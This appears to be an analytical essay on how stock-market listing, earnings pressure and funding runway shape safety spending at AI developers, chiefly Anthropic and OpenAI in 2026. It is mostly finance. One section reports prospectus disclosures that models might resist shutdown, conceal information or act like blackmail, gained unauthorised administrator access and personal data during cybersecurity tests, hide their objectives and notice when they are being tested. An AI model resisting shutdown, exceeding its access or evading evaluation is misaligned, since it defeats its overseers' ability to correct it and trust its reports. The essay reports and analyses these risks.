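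The values behind their charts show how large the effect can be. A project needs 100 in each period. It then has a 50 percent chance of attracting a buyer, a 20 percent chance of failing and a 30 percent chance of needing another 100. A buyer pays 300 if the project could raise more money elsewhere but only 100 otherwise. Good and bad funding conditions each have an 80 percent chance of lasting another period, and investors want a return of 10 percent. With the same technology in every case, the project would be worth 50 more than it costs if funding were always certain, and is worth 23 more if funding is available now but could disappear. Once investors expect others to stay away, it is worth 35 less than it costs, and nobody invests.

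A richer backer doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it faces the same calculation in the next period and will also want to stop funding the project. To avoid this, a backer needs enough capital to fund the project indefinitely, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf put at $50 million for a project that needs $5 million a period. A binding promise to keep paying can also work. But if the project turns out to be hopeless, its managers will probably spend the promised money anyway, so investors are reluctant to promise much to experimental projects. A coal power station can raise all its money at the start, while a refinery for an untested biofuel has to go back to investors after each trial. Projects that must pass through many stages before earning revenue are the most likely to lose funding.

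Safe Superintelligence fits that description much better than Anthropic does. The model treats a company as a single project, so it can't predict which team would lose its budget if money became scarce. People who apply it to safety work must also assume that managers would protect whatever brings in revenue soonest. That is plausible, since managers would need sales to impress the few investors still willing to fund them.

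### What abundant money pays for

The same two economists had already found signs that the supply of money changes what investors back. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2004. Of those first funded in busy quarters for venture investment, 32 percent had gone bankrupt by the end of 2010, compared with 18 percent of those first funded in quiet quarters. But the busy-quarter companies that reached the stock market were worth an average of $376 million just before listing, compared with $200 million for the quiet-quarter companies that did, and other inventors cited their patents more often. So investors seem to have taken bigger risks in booms, rather than simply choosing worse companies.

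Booms might also happen because exciting technologies attract money. To separate the two explanations, the economists looked at how much buyout funds, which buy established companies, had raised one to two years earlier. Pension funds and universities tend to put money into buyout and venture funds together, whatever start-ups are working on. The pattern held when the economists used only the part of venture investment that this earlier fundraising predicted. It also held when they compared investments by the same venture firm, so reckless newcomers were not the only cause.

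This is good evidence that plentiful money makes investors more willing to back unusual projects, though not necessarily careful ones. The study classifies companies by market conditions when they first raised money, so it can't show what they cut when a boom ended.

### How quarterly results can trap managers

A listed company with plenty of cash may still face earnings pressure, the incentive to meet the profit or revenue that analysts and shareholders expect this quarter. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed how this pressure can lead to short-termism, in which managers give up larger long-run value to improve results that investors see soon. In his model, managers do this even though investors are rational and know that they are doing it.

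Suppose a listed AI developer would earn $1 billion a year if it did all its safety testing. One set of tests costs $100 million and prevents $150 million of refunds and emergency repairs the following year. Investors want a 10 percent return, so those savings are worth $136 million today and the tests are a good investment. But outsiders see only total profit. If it rises by $100 million, they can't tell whether the business has improved or managers have skipped some tests. Suppose they expect 30 cents of every unexpected dollar of profit to recur every year. Skipping the tests then adds $30 million a year to the profit they expect, which raises the company's market value by $300 million.

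A manager owns 1 percent of the company and will sell a tenth of her shares this year. As in Stein's model, the company pays out all its profit to shareholders. If she skips the tests, she receives an extra $1 million from this year's profit and $300,000 from the higher price of the shares she sells. Next year's costs reduce the value of the shares she keeps by about $1.23 million in today's money. Overall, she gains roughly $73,000, while the company loses $36 million in long-run value.

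More generally, managers in the model cut spending until the last dollar they save costs the company this much a year later:

(1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + sa/r)

Here r is the return investors want, s is the fraction of their shares that managers sell, and a is the part of an unexpected dollar of profit that investors treat as permanent. With the numbers above, the answer is $1.59. Managers who never sold shares would stop at $1.10, where cutting begins to hurt the company.

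Investors eventually learn to expect the missing tests. In the table, underlying profit means what the company would earn if it always did them.

| What managers do | What investors expect | Reported profit | Underlying profit investors infer | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every year | Testing | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $10.0 billion |
| Skip the tests for the first time | Testing | $1,100 million | $1,100 million | $10.3 billion |
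| Skip the tests every year | No testing | $950 million | $1,000 million | $9.5 billion |
| Resume testing | No testing | $850 million | $900 million | $9.2 billion |

Once skipping tests is normal, it no longer fools investors, and the company is worth $500 million less than if it had always tested. But a manager who resumes testing has to pay for both the new tests and the ones skipped last year. Investors mistake the low profit for a weaker business, and the company's market value falls by another $300 million. She could tell them the real reason, but a manager whose business was failing might say the same thing.

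The trap depends on investors not seeing what managers cut. Stein thought managers were least likely to cut spending on factories and equipment, because accounts show it clearly. By that reasoning, a listed AI developer would sooner cut safety tests than data centres, unless it published reliable figures for safety spending. He also argued that companies with less spare cash feel more pressure, because they expect to sell new shares and need a good price. Anthropic's listing and the private sale together raised more than $100 billion, which should have eased that part of the pressure for now.

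Unlike the tests in the example, many important safety tests would never pay for themselves, because they mainly prevent harm to outsiders. A manager who cared only about profit would skip those tests at a private company too. For a manager who also cares about outsiders, selling shares raises the personal cost of running them. In the example, a $100 million test that benefits only outsiders costs her $1.3 million instead of $1 million.

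### What finance executives said they would cut

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 financial executives what they would do if, near the end of a quarter, their company looked likely to miss its earnings target. Eighty percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance. Fifty-five percent would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8 percent would change their accounting assumptions, perhaps because the survey came in 2003, soon after the Enron scandal.

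The researchers also described a project that would return 16 percent to a company whose capital cost 12 percent. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, but at 59 percent if the project would make it miss them by ten cents a share. One finance chief compared a missed target to a cockroach, because people who see one assume there are hundreds behind the wall. Investors in Stein's model react similarly when profit falls unexpectedly.

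Ninety percent of executives at technology companies said they would reduce discretionary spending, compared with 79 percent elsewhere. But so did 86 percent of executives at private companies, slightly more than at listed ones, so the survey doesn't show that a listing causes companies to make these cuts. Seventy percent of private companies wanted to meet their targets to avoid breaking the terms of their loans, compared with 27 percent of listed companies, and private companies were far less likely to be thinking about a share price.

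Only about one in ten of the executives approached for the survey replied. They described what they might do, not what they had done, and none of the questions were about safety. Still, people rarely exaggerate their willingness to harm their own company, so the true figures may be higher.

### Warnings around Anthropic's listing

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School applied similar reasoning to Anthropic when it listed. He gave NPR the example of an argument over whether to delay a very advanced model by a couple of months for extra tests. If Anthropic's safety decisions hurt its profits, he said, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company. He thought the founders and employees might also join forces against the trust that can appoint most of the company's directors.

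Employees have a lot to lose. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 staff hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million per employee on average. If a delayed model lowered the share price by 10 percent, the average employee would be $4.4 million poorer. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. In Stein's model, people are tempted to favour this year's results because of the shares they plan to sell.

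Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), she asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will reconsider some of their models' restrictions as competition grows from Chinese models that answer almost anything. A private company would face that competition too, so this part of her warning depends less on the listing.

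Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, written before the listing, argues that Anthropic will have to choose between funding its plans for innovation, perhaps at a loss, and delivering results to shareholders. Forrester expected Anthropic to prioritize lower costs over new abilities in its coding tool. If that is right, earnings pressure could slow the AI race as well as reduce safety budgets.

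On the day of the listing, Amodei answered that Anthropic would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". By early December, the company had been listed for just over two weeks and had not yet gone through a full quarter.

### Whether share prices already count distant profits

A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, even those many years away. If a safety test will prevent an expensive disaster in 2030, the share price should rise as soon as investors hear about the test. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* sets out this objection. In its example, a company modernises its equipment, and even a trader who sells within days can profit from an investment that takes years to pay off. The economist Michael Jensen pointed out in the 1980s that young biotechnology companies had high share prices while still losing money. He also cited evidence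 that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments.

Stein agreed that investors look far ahead. In his model, the share price is their best estimate of all future profits, but they can base it only on what they see. He wasn't reassured that share prices rise after companies announce projects, because a manager who insists on getting back $1.59 for every dollar will announce only excellent ones. Investors will be pleased with those, but their reaction is no evidence about the merely good projects she rejected.

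He thought Jensen had a better point about start-ups. When a company's future depends on a product that doesn't exist yet, this year's profit is a poor guide to later profits. If investors in the earlier example treated only 5 cents of an unexpected dollar as permanent, managers would stop cutting at $1.28 instead of $1.59 and would keep the tests. But this protection fades as a company matures. An investor told Stein that analysts joked about not worrying about a high-tech start-up's current earnings until they turned positive.

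Investors may judge an AI developer by its sales. Aghion and Stein (2008) studied how companies choose between growth and profit margins when stock market investors can change which of the two they reward. While investors care most about growth, a developer has more reason to shorten tests that delay a release than to dismiss its safety researchers. If investors start to care more about margins, the developer also has more reason to cut spending on the researchers' salaries and computing power.

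## The case that public markets and financial discipline do safety no harm

The manager in Stein's model can skip safety tests because investors see only total profit. People who think a stock market listing does safety no harm reply that markets are more patient than the model suggests, and that a listed company must tell investors much more than a private one. They also point out that a company never has to repay money it raises by selling shares.

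### Money that never falls due

Suppose a laboratory needs $2 billion a year for five years. If it raises private money every 18 months, it has to go back to investors three times. With a 90 percent chance of success each time, its chance of getting through all three rounds is only 73 percent. It could instead borrow $10 billion for three years at 10 percent. It would then spend $3 billion a year including interest, and have $1 billion left when the $10 billion came due. If it sells $10 billion of shares on the stock market, it has enough money for all five years and nothing to repay.

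A private company that raised $10 billion in a single round would be just as secure for those five years. A listing helps mainly by reducing the pressure earlier investors can put on the company. Once the shares trade, venture funds nearing their ten-year deadline can sell to a pension fund instead of pressing the company to find a buyer. Their preferred shares usually convert to common shares at the listing, so the funds also lose the right to get their money back first and, in many cases, a veto over new funding.

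A listed company can often sell more shares within days. If a crash halves its value from $1 trillion to $500 billion, raising $20 billion means giving new investors about 4 percent of the company instead of 2. That is expensive for existing shareholders, but better than raising nothing, which is what happens in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model of private fundraising when investors expect others to stay away. Amazon listed in 1997 and lost more than 90 percent of its market value when the internet boom ended, but it survived and made its first annual profit in 2003. It was lucky to have borrowed nearly $700 million just before the crash. It also dismissed about 15 percent of its staff in 2001.

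Anthropic had little need for more cash when it listed, since by Mowshowitz's count it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before then. But it has also promised to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it on computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That is 11 times what the listing raised. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, says that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that a default on one obligation could trigger defaults on others. Although shareholders can't demand their money back, a developer that uses it to sign such contracts takes on creditors who can demand payment.

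### Whether stock markets are too impatient

Investors often put high values on companies with no profits. In the quarter before its listing, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, and investors still bought a record amount of its shares. The accounts showed that $5 billion of expensive short-term computing was largely responsible, so investors had good reason, in Stein's terms, to treat the loss as temporary. They would not make the same allowance for a safety budget that the company doesn't report separately.

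Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, tested critics' complaint, made for at least 35 years, that companies sacrifice their future for short-term results. If the critics were right, profits should have shrunk by then, and private funds should have earned unusually good returns from the long-term projects that listed companies passed up. Kaplan found little evidence for either prediction. But profits are a poor guide to work that protects outsiders, because a company that skipped every test whose benefits went to other people would look healthier on his measures.

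Roe (2020), in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact*, applied a similar test to the whole American economy. If the stock market were forcing companies to give up research, national research spending should have fallen, but it was steady or rising, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the paper. Roe (2022), in *Stock Market Short-Termism*, also warned that findings about particular kinds of company don't necessarily add up to an effect on the economy. For instance, if one company abandons a promising drug, another may develop it.

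This is less reassuring for AI safety, because rivals cannot test a model that its developer has not released. National research spending totals also do not separate work that makes models more powerful from work that makes them safer, so a developer could move its entire safety team to other research without changing the total.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in the second of his essays on pacing that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model follows human intentions and values). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. Amodei said that Anthropic might extend the delay in January and was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work.

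If shareholders always punished delay, the price should have fallen. However, some buyers may have been responding to weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Others may have hoped that the regulation Amodei proposed in the same essay would slow Anthropic's rivals. AI stocks fell in September after his earlier call for a slowdown (Sunil, 2026, *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*). Investors had more to fear from that call, because an industry-wide slowdown would also hurt companies that sell chips and data centres. A rise on one morning is weak evidence of how patient Anthropic's shareholders would be after two quarters of falling sales.

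### Whether tight budgets end dangerous projects

Financial discipline might protect the public by ending projects that should never have started. In a 1986 paper, Michael Jensen wrote about companies with more cash than good uses for it. His main example was the oil industry, where managers spent too much on exploration and bought unrelated businesses, including a department store chain. He wanted them to return the spare cash to shareholders. Forrester makes a milder version of this argument about Anthropic. It says Anthropic has more money than it can spend, and it expects the listing to impose discipline.

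Suppose a developer spends $9.5 billion a year on making its models more capable and $500 million on safety, and shareholders make it cut the total to $7 billion. Even if it cuts safety spending by four-fifths, to $100 million, its capabilities spending still falls by 27 percent. Whether the public is better off with a weaker model that nobody has tested properly depends on how dangerous the developer's models already are.

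Shareholders would also tend to end the least profitable projects, which may not be the most dangerous ones. Using AI to speed up AI research alarms many safety researchers, but Mowshowitz considers it the core of Anthropic's business plan. Shareholders who wanted the best return on each dollar would probably ask for more of it. And a listing that raises a record sum doesn't tighten a company's budget, at least at first, so people who welcome the extra time that money provides can't also expect scarcity to impose much discipline in the same year.

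### What Anthropic told investors

American law requires a company to describe the risks to its business before it lists its shares. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement contains a serious falsehood or omits something important, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* predicts that public scrutiny will force AI companies to confront problems that could be overlooked in private funding rounds.

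*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave these risks 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, the part of the filing written for investors. Besides warning of existential risk, the company said its models might resist being shut down, conceal information or behave in ways resembling blackmail. Four models had already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

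Some of the warnings concern safety work itself. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that the company told investors its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Models also do a growing share of the company's research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Anthropic added that a model may notice when it is being tested, which limits what the tests can show. These admissions are more useful than the warning about extinction for judging whether the company's safety work is adequate, because they identify specific weaknesses.

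Much of this was already public. In September, Amodei had written about losing control of AI systems in an essay that linked to a redacted risk report from August. Anthropic had disclosed more about safety spending outside the prospectus. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, notes that Anthropic gave investors no figure for that spending. Anthropic did tell them that the returns on it were unclear. Earlier that month, the company had said that safety took about 6 percent of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

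### Three versions of one warning

Disclosure law may have had more effect on what Anthropic revealed about the speed of its research. Its safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what the company said in three versions of the prospectus.

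| Date filed | Would Anthropic notice its research speeding up? | Had it met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice until afterwards | No warning that it was close |
| 2 November | In the past it had not noticed until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | Same as on 2 November | Yes, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

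American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet on that ground. Alphabet had told investors that its risks had not materially changed, even though Google had already found a privacy flaw in its social network. This rule encourages corrections like Anthropic's admission of 2 November, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for making it. Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Without the listing, the public might have learned of the decision later.

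Anthropic was also under pressure from METR, which had read the unredacted August report and published a review of it on 5 November. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought the company could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's staff could check evidence that shareholders never saw. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, saying that such information could help other developers move faster, so investors know what it concluded but can't judge whether it was right.

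### Warnings without obligations

Critics of risk sections argue that companies write them largely to protect themselves. Investors who lose money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company has already disclosed, so its lawyers have a reason to list as many as they can. Length is therefore a poor measure of candour. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's, but the quantum computing company Quantinuum wrote 50,400 with no extinction risk to explain. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's section, despite its length, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down.

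In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company describes harms only as possible costs to itself. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, keeps a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed, such as a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. He found one passing mention of overreliance on AI in the prospectus and nothing about workers losing their skills. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti wants it to add a "Public Risk Statement" explaining who checks an AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. This would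 fill a gap, because securities law protects buyers of shares, and an outsider harmed by a model can't sue under it.

Warning investors about a risk doesn't oblige a company to reduce it. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting its threshold. It plans to record critical development work and use AI to watch for security threats, but those plans come from its own safety policy, which it can revise. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for the warnings, as Anthropic had to state on the cover of its filing.

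Still, a listed company has to update its main risks in regular reports, and anyone can compare them, as Zinner did with the prospectus. If Anthropic's ability to test its models gets worse, shareholders who were not told may be able to sue, so the company has a reason to disclose it. Disclosure helps outsiders notice when safety work is falling behind, but it gives them no power to slow the company down. Investors do have some power, but they bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares nine days after learning, on 10 November, that the company had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated research.

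## How long the money lasts: cash burn, runway and repeated funding rounds

Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products, but in early December 2026 their finances looked very different. Anthropic had just completed the largest listing on record. OpenAI had been trying since September to raise about a sixth as much and had not finished. These figures roughly indicate how much room each company has for safety work.

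### What the accounts show

Anthropic has to publish accounts, but its third-quarter figures are unaudited because auditors normally sign off only on full-year accounts. OpenAI is private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from journalists who have spoken to its investors or seen what it told them. In the table, "filed" figures come from Anthropic's listing documents, "stated" figures from company announcements, and "reported" figures from journalists. Shao (2026), *Anthropic's third quarter results*, covers Anthropic's cash position, and Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, collects the reports about OpenAI.

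| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | No public figure | $131.8 billion on 30 September (filed); roughly $200 billion expected after the listing (reported) |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion (reported) | Nearly $17 billion (filed) |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion, including pay in shares (reported) | $567 million (filed) |
| Further accounting charge that used no cash, third quarter | No public figure | Almost $22 billion (filed) |
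| Cash burn | $45 billion expected in 2026, $40 billion in 2027 (reported) | None from operations, which generated $6.6 billion from January to September (filed) |
| Latest fundraising | Seeking $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, 2 December (reported) | $117.6 billion before fees, 20 November (stated) |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | No filed total | $900.9 billion, 10 November (filed) |

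Anthropic's total loss for the third quarter was about $23 billion, but this included a $22 billion charge that used no cash. Mowshowitz traces an earlier $80 billion loss to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through notes that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic records the notes as debt at their current value, so when its shares gain value, the debt grows and the increase counts as a loss. Amazon still held notes for about 1.55 billion shares after the listing, so each $1 rise in the share price adds roughly $1.5 billion to Anthropic's reported losses.

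Dividing Anthropic's September cash by its total quarterly loss would suggest a runway of less than 18 months, even though its operations were bringing in money.

Operating losses leave out the notes but still differ from cash burn. Paying staff in shares increases the loss without using cash, while buying equipment uses cash before the full cost appears in the loss. If a company buys $4 billion of servers and spreads the cost over four years, it spends all $4 billion at once, but only $1 billion appears in the first year's operating loss. This timing difference affects OpenAI more, because it often buys its chips and servers while Anthropic relies more on renting, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) points out. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, but its cash burn is a better guide to how long its money will last.

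### OpenAI's unfinished round

OpenAI began the round hoping to raise $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, but by the end of October it was asking for $20 billion. Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI stocks fell, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). In early December OpenAI was still looking for the money and had given investors more time to decide.

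Investors' complaints were partly about OpenAI itself. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that they found its finances opaque and worried about how fast it was spending. In September it had told them that its annualized revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had said a month earlier.

The spending forecasts have also been unreliable. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). This implies that the earlier forecast was about $25 billion. At the rate OpenAI expects for 2027, $20 billion would last six months. The table shows what would happen if the 2027 forecast were also wrong.

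| What happens in 2027 | Cash burn for the year | How long $20 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI meets its forecast | $40 billion | 6 months |
| It exceeds the forecast by 80 percent again | $72 billion | 3.3 months |
| Revenue is $50 billion and spending goes ahead as planned | $95 billion | 2.5 months |

OpenAI would surely cut its spending before the third case lasted very long. But the company's forecast relies on revenue tripling from $35 billion to $105 billion. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

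In a July presentation, the company forecast that between 2026 and 2030 it would use $278 billion more cash than it generated, equivalent to nearly 14 rounds of $20 billion. If it raised the whole amount by selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would give up roughly a fifth of the company. It also plans to borrow, but it has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It has postponed its listing, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless opinion of AI companies improves quickly.

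Cutting safety research would hardly extend the runway. OpenAI doesn't publish what it spends on safety, but suppose it spends $1 billion a year. Cutting it all would reduce the expected burn for 2027 from $40 billion to $39 billion, and $20 billion in cash would last about five days longer. Shortening the tests that delay a release would be more tempting.

### Anthropic's cash and the bills ahead

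Anthropic's listing raised $93.5 billion. The usual figure of $81.3 billion is the amount at pricing on 18 November, before the banks running the sale used their right to buy another 147 million shares. Existing shareholders received about $2 billion of the total. Anthropic (2026) put its own proceeds at $91.6 billion, plus $26 billion from a private placement in which seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought shares at the same price. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees.

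Adding that to the September cash gives about $249 billion, well above the roughly $200 billion that Phillips reported. The lower figure is the more cautious one to use, and it may reflect an earlier, smaller version of the sale or money that Anthropic planned to spend soon afterwards. Google has also agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than either figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule from the 10 November version of the prospectus. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

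Other published totals are much lower, mainly because they count different things. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That leaves out, for instance, a five-year arrangement with the chip company Broadcom under which Anthropic will pay about $125.2 billion in rent. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a figure of $417 billion for future leases of computing and infrastructure. A total for leases can miss a great deal of computing, because accountants generally count a contract for particular machines as a lease and a contract for general cloud capacity as a purchase. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a maximum for computing, whereas Sean's $276 billion is a minimum.

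Some of the differences come from timing. The minimum owed to Microsoft was $44.9 billion in the version of the prospectus filed at the start of November and $47.2 billion in the final one. Mowshowitz based the estimate of roughly $800 billion on the first version. The smaller totals probably overlap with the $900.9 billion, so adding them would count the same contracts twice.

These commitments also differ from ordinary debt. Anthropic owes the $276 billion whether or not it uses the computers, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver them. If a data center opens six months late, the bills start late too.

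In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts these fixed bills with customers who can leave at any time. Amodei addressed this danger in December 2025, saying that Anthropic plans its computing around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. The scenario isn't public, but it is possible to work out how long the money would last if the company stopped growing.

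Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, of which $9.9 billion went on computing and infrastructure and $7.6 billion on everything else. Suppose that revenue stays at $17 billion a quarter and those other costs stay the same, that the company buys no computing beyond its commitments, and that it pays every cost in cash.

| | 12 months from October 2026 | Each quarter after that, to the end of 2030 |
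|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $68.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Committed spending | $70.7 billion | $29.3 billion |
| Other operating costs | $30.4 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Cash used | $33.1 billion | $19.9 billion |

Anthropic would run out of money in late 2029 if it started with $200 billion, and in mid-2030 if it started with $249 billion. If revenue fell by a quarter and stayed there, $200 billion would last until spring 2029. Revenue could fall by about that much without a general slump in AI, because two clients provide nearly a quarter of it, according to Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*.

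If revenue averaged $22.4 billion a quarter, a third more than in the third quarter, the $200 billion would last until the end of 2030. One more quarter of growth at the latest rate, nearly 47 percent, would take revenue past that level. So Amodei's statement that Anthropic can pay its bills in a bad scenario looks plausible for the next few years. But the calculation assumes low costs. Anthropic will probably hire more people, and it may again have to buy expensive short-term computing, as it did in the third quarter. It would also start 2031 with no cash and about $449 billion of commitments still to pay.

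### Paying for a 90-day delay

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), Rohan Sharma, who helps write international technical standards for AI, suggests how boards could find out whether they can afford caution. He imagines a safety team that wants more testing when customers are already waiting for a new model and the company has reserved the computers to run it. Before approving any launch, he says, the board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The finance chief would list the computing bills and customer obligations that would continue during the delay, then work out the effect on cash, staff pay and the company's forecasts. Sharma calls this a stress test and doesn't claim that 90 days is the right length for every delay. The pause in training that Anthropic announced on 30 November had a minimum length of six weeks, about half as long as the delay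 in Sharma's test.

The table applies his test to both companies. The first three rows use third-quarter costs and revenue. The last row shows the case where sales stop after spending has grown. For Anthropic, it replaces the $9.9 billion computing bill with about $26.6 billion, the average quarterly commitment from October 2026 to the end of 2030 ($451.6 billion over 17 quarters). For OpenAI, it uses a quarter of the $145 billion in 2027 spending that its revenue and cash burn forecasts imply.

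| What happens for 90 days | Cash Anthropic uses | Share of $200 billion | Cash OpenAI uses | Share of a $20 billion round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stay at their third-quarter level | $0.6 billion | 0.3% | $13.5 billion | 68% |
| Sales halve | $9.1 billion | 5% | $18.5 billion | 93% |
| Sales stop | $17.5 billion | 9% | $23.5 billion | 118% |
| Sales stop after spending has grown | $34.2 billion | 17% | $36.3 billion | 181% |

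The test counts every operating cost as a cash payment, which overstates cash spending because both companies pay staff partly in shares. It also assumes that neither company cuts costs, borrows or recovers the lost sales later. For OpenAI, the first three rows leave out the upfront cost of buying servers. But a rough check using the company's cash forecasts gives a similar result. Revenue of $35 billion and a cash burn of $45 billion imply spending of about $80 billion in 2026, or $20 billion a quarter, so three months without sales would use up the whole round.

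Anthropic's percentage is a share of nearly all its cash, while OpenAI's is a share of only the new money it hopes to raise. OpenAI may have enough left from earlier rounds to survive the delay, but outsiders can't tell.

Anthropic's computing row also depends on how many of its current bills the commitments already include. If they include none, the $26.6 billion would be added to the full $17.5 billion, and the delay would use 22 percent of Anthropic's cash.

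Assuming that all sales stop is extreme, because a developer that holds back a new model can keep selling its old ones. It would more likely lose the growth that the new model would have brought. If Anthropic had expected revenue to grow another 47 percent in a quarter and the delay kept it flat, the company would lose $8 billion of sales, or 4 percent of $200 billion. For OpenAI, losing 50 percent growth on $10 billion of revenue would cost $5 billion, or 25 percent of the round.

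Anthropic can therefore afford a 90-day delay now, but may find one harder to afford later. In the example where its revenue stops growing, it would have about $67 billion left at the end of 2028, and a quarter without sales would then use $37 billion, more than half of what was left.

Ordinary safety research costs much less than delay. Anthropic's gross margin of about 85 percent implies that serving customers cost it roughly $2.5 billion in the third quarter. If all of that was computing, the other $7.4 billion or so of the computing bill went on research and training. If safety always took 6 percent of that, the share Anthropic gave for its sample week in July, its computing would cost about $440 million a quarter, or $1.8 billion a year. Doubling that spending for a year would use less than 1 percent of $200 billion, and the extra researchers' salaries would not raise that share much.

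Cash also can't buy computing power immediately. Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more for capacity it needs sooner. If a safety team suddenly needs twice as many chips, the company has to buy short-term capacity at the higher price or take chips from another team. It could do either without endangering its survival.

Shareholders may object well before the cash runs low. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who studies stock market listings, told Fortune that Anthropic would need a path to at least $100 billion a year in after-tax profit to justify a valuation above $1.4 trillion. Investors who bought in expecting that growth could reasonably worry about losing $8 billion of sales, even though the company can easily afford it.

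### Whether late 2026 is a downturn

AI share prices fell in the autumn of 2026 and investors became more selective, but there was no general shortage of money for AI. Anthropic's listing is the clearest evidence. Large investors placed orders worth about $400 billion, according to *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the offer price was about 41 percent higher than the price in the private round in May. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed 17 percent above the offer price on the first day of trading, while American stock indexes were at seven-month lows.

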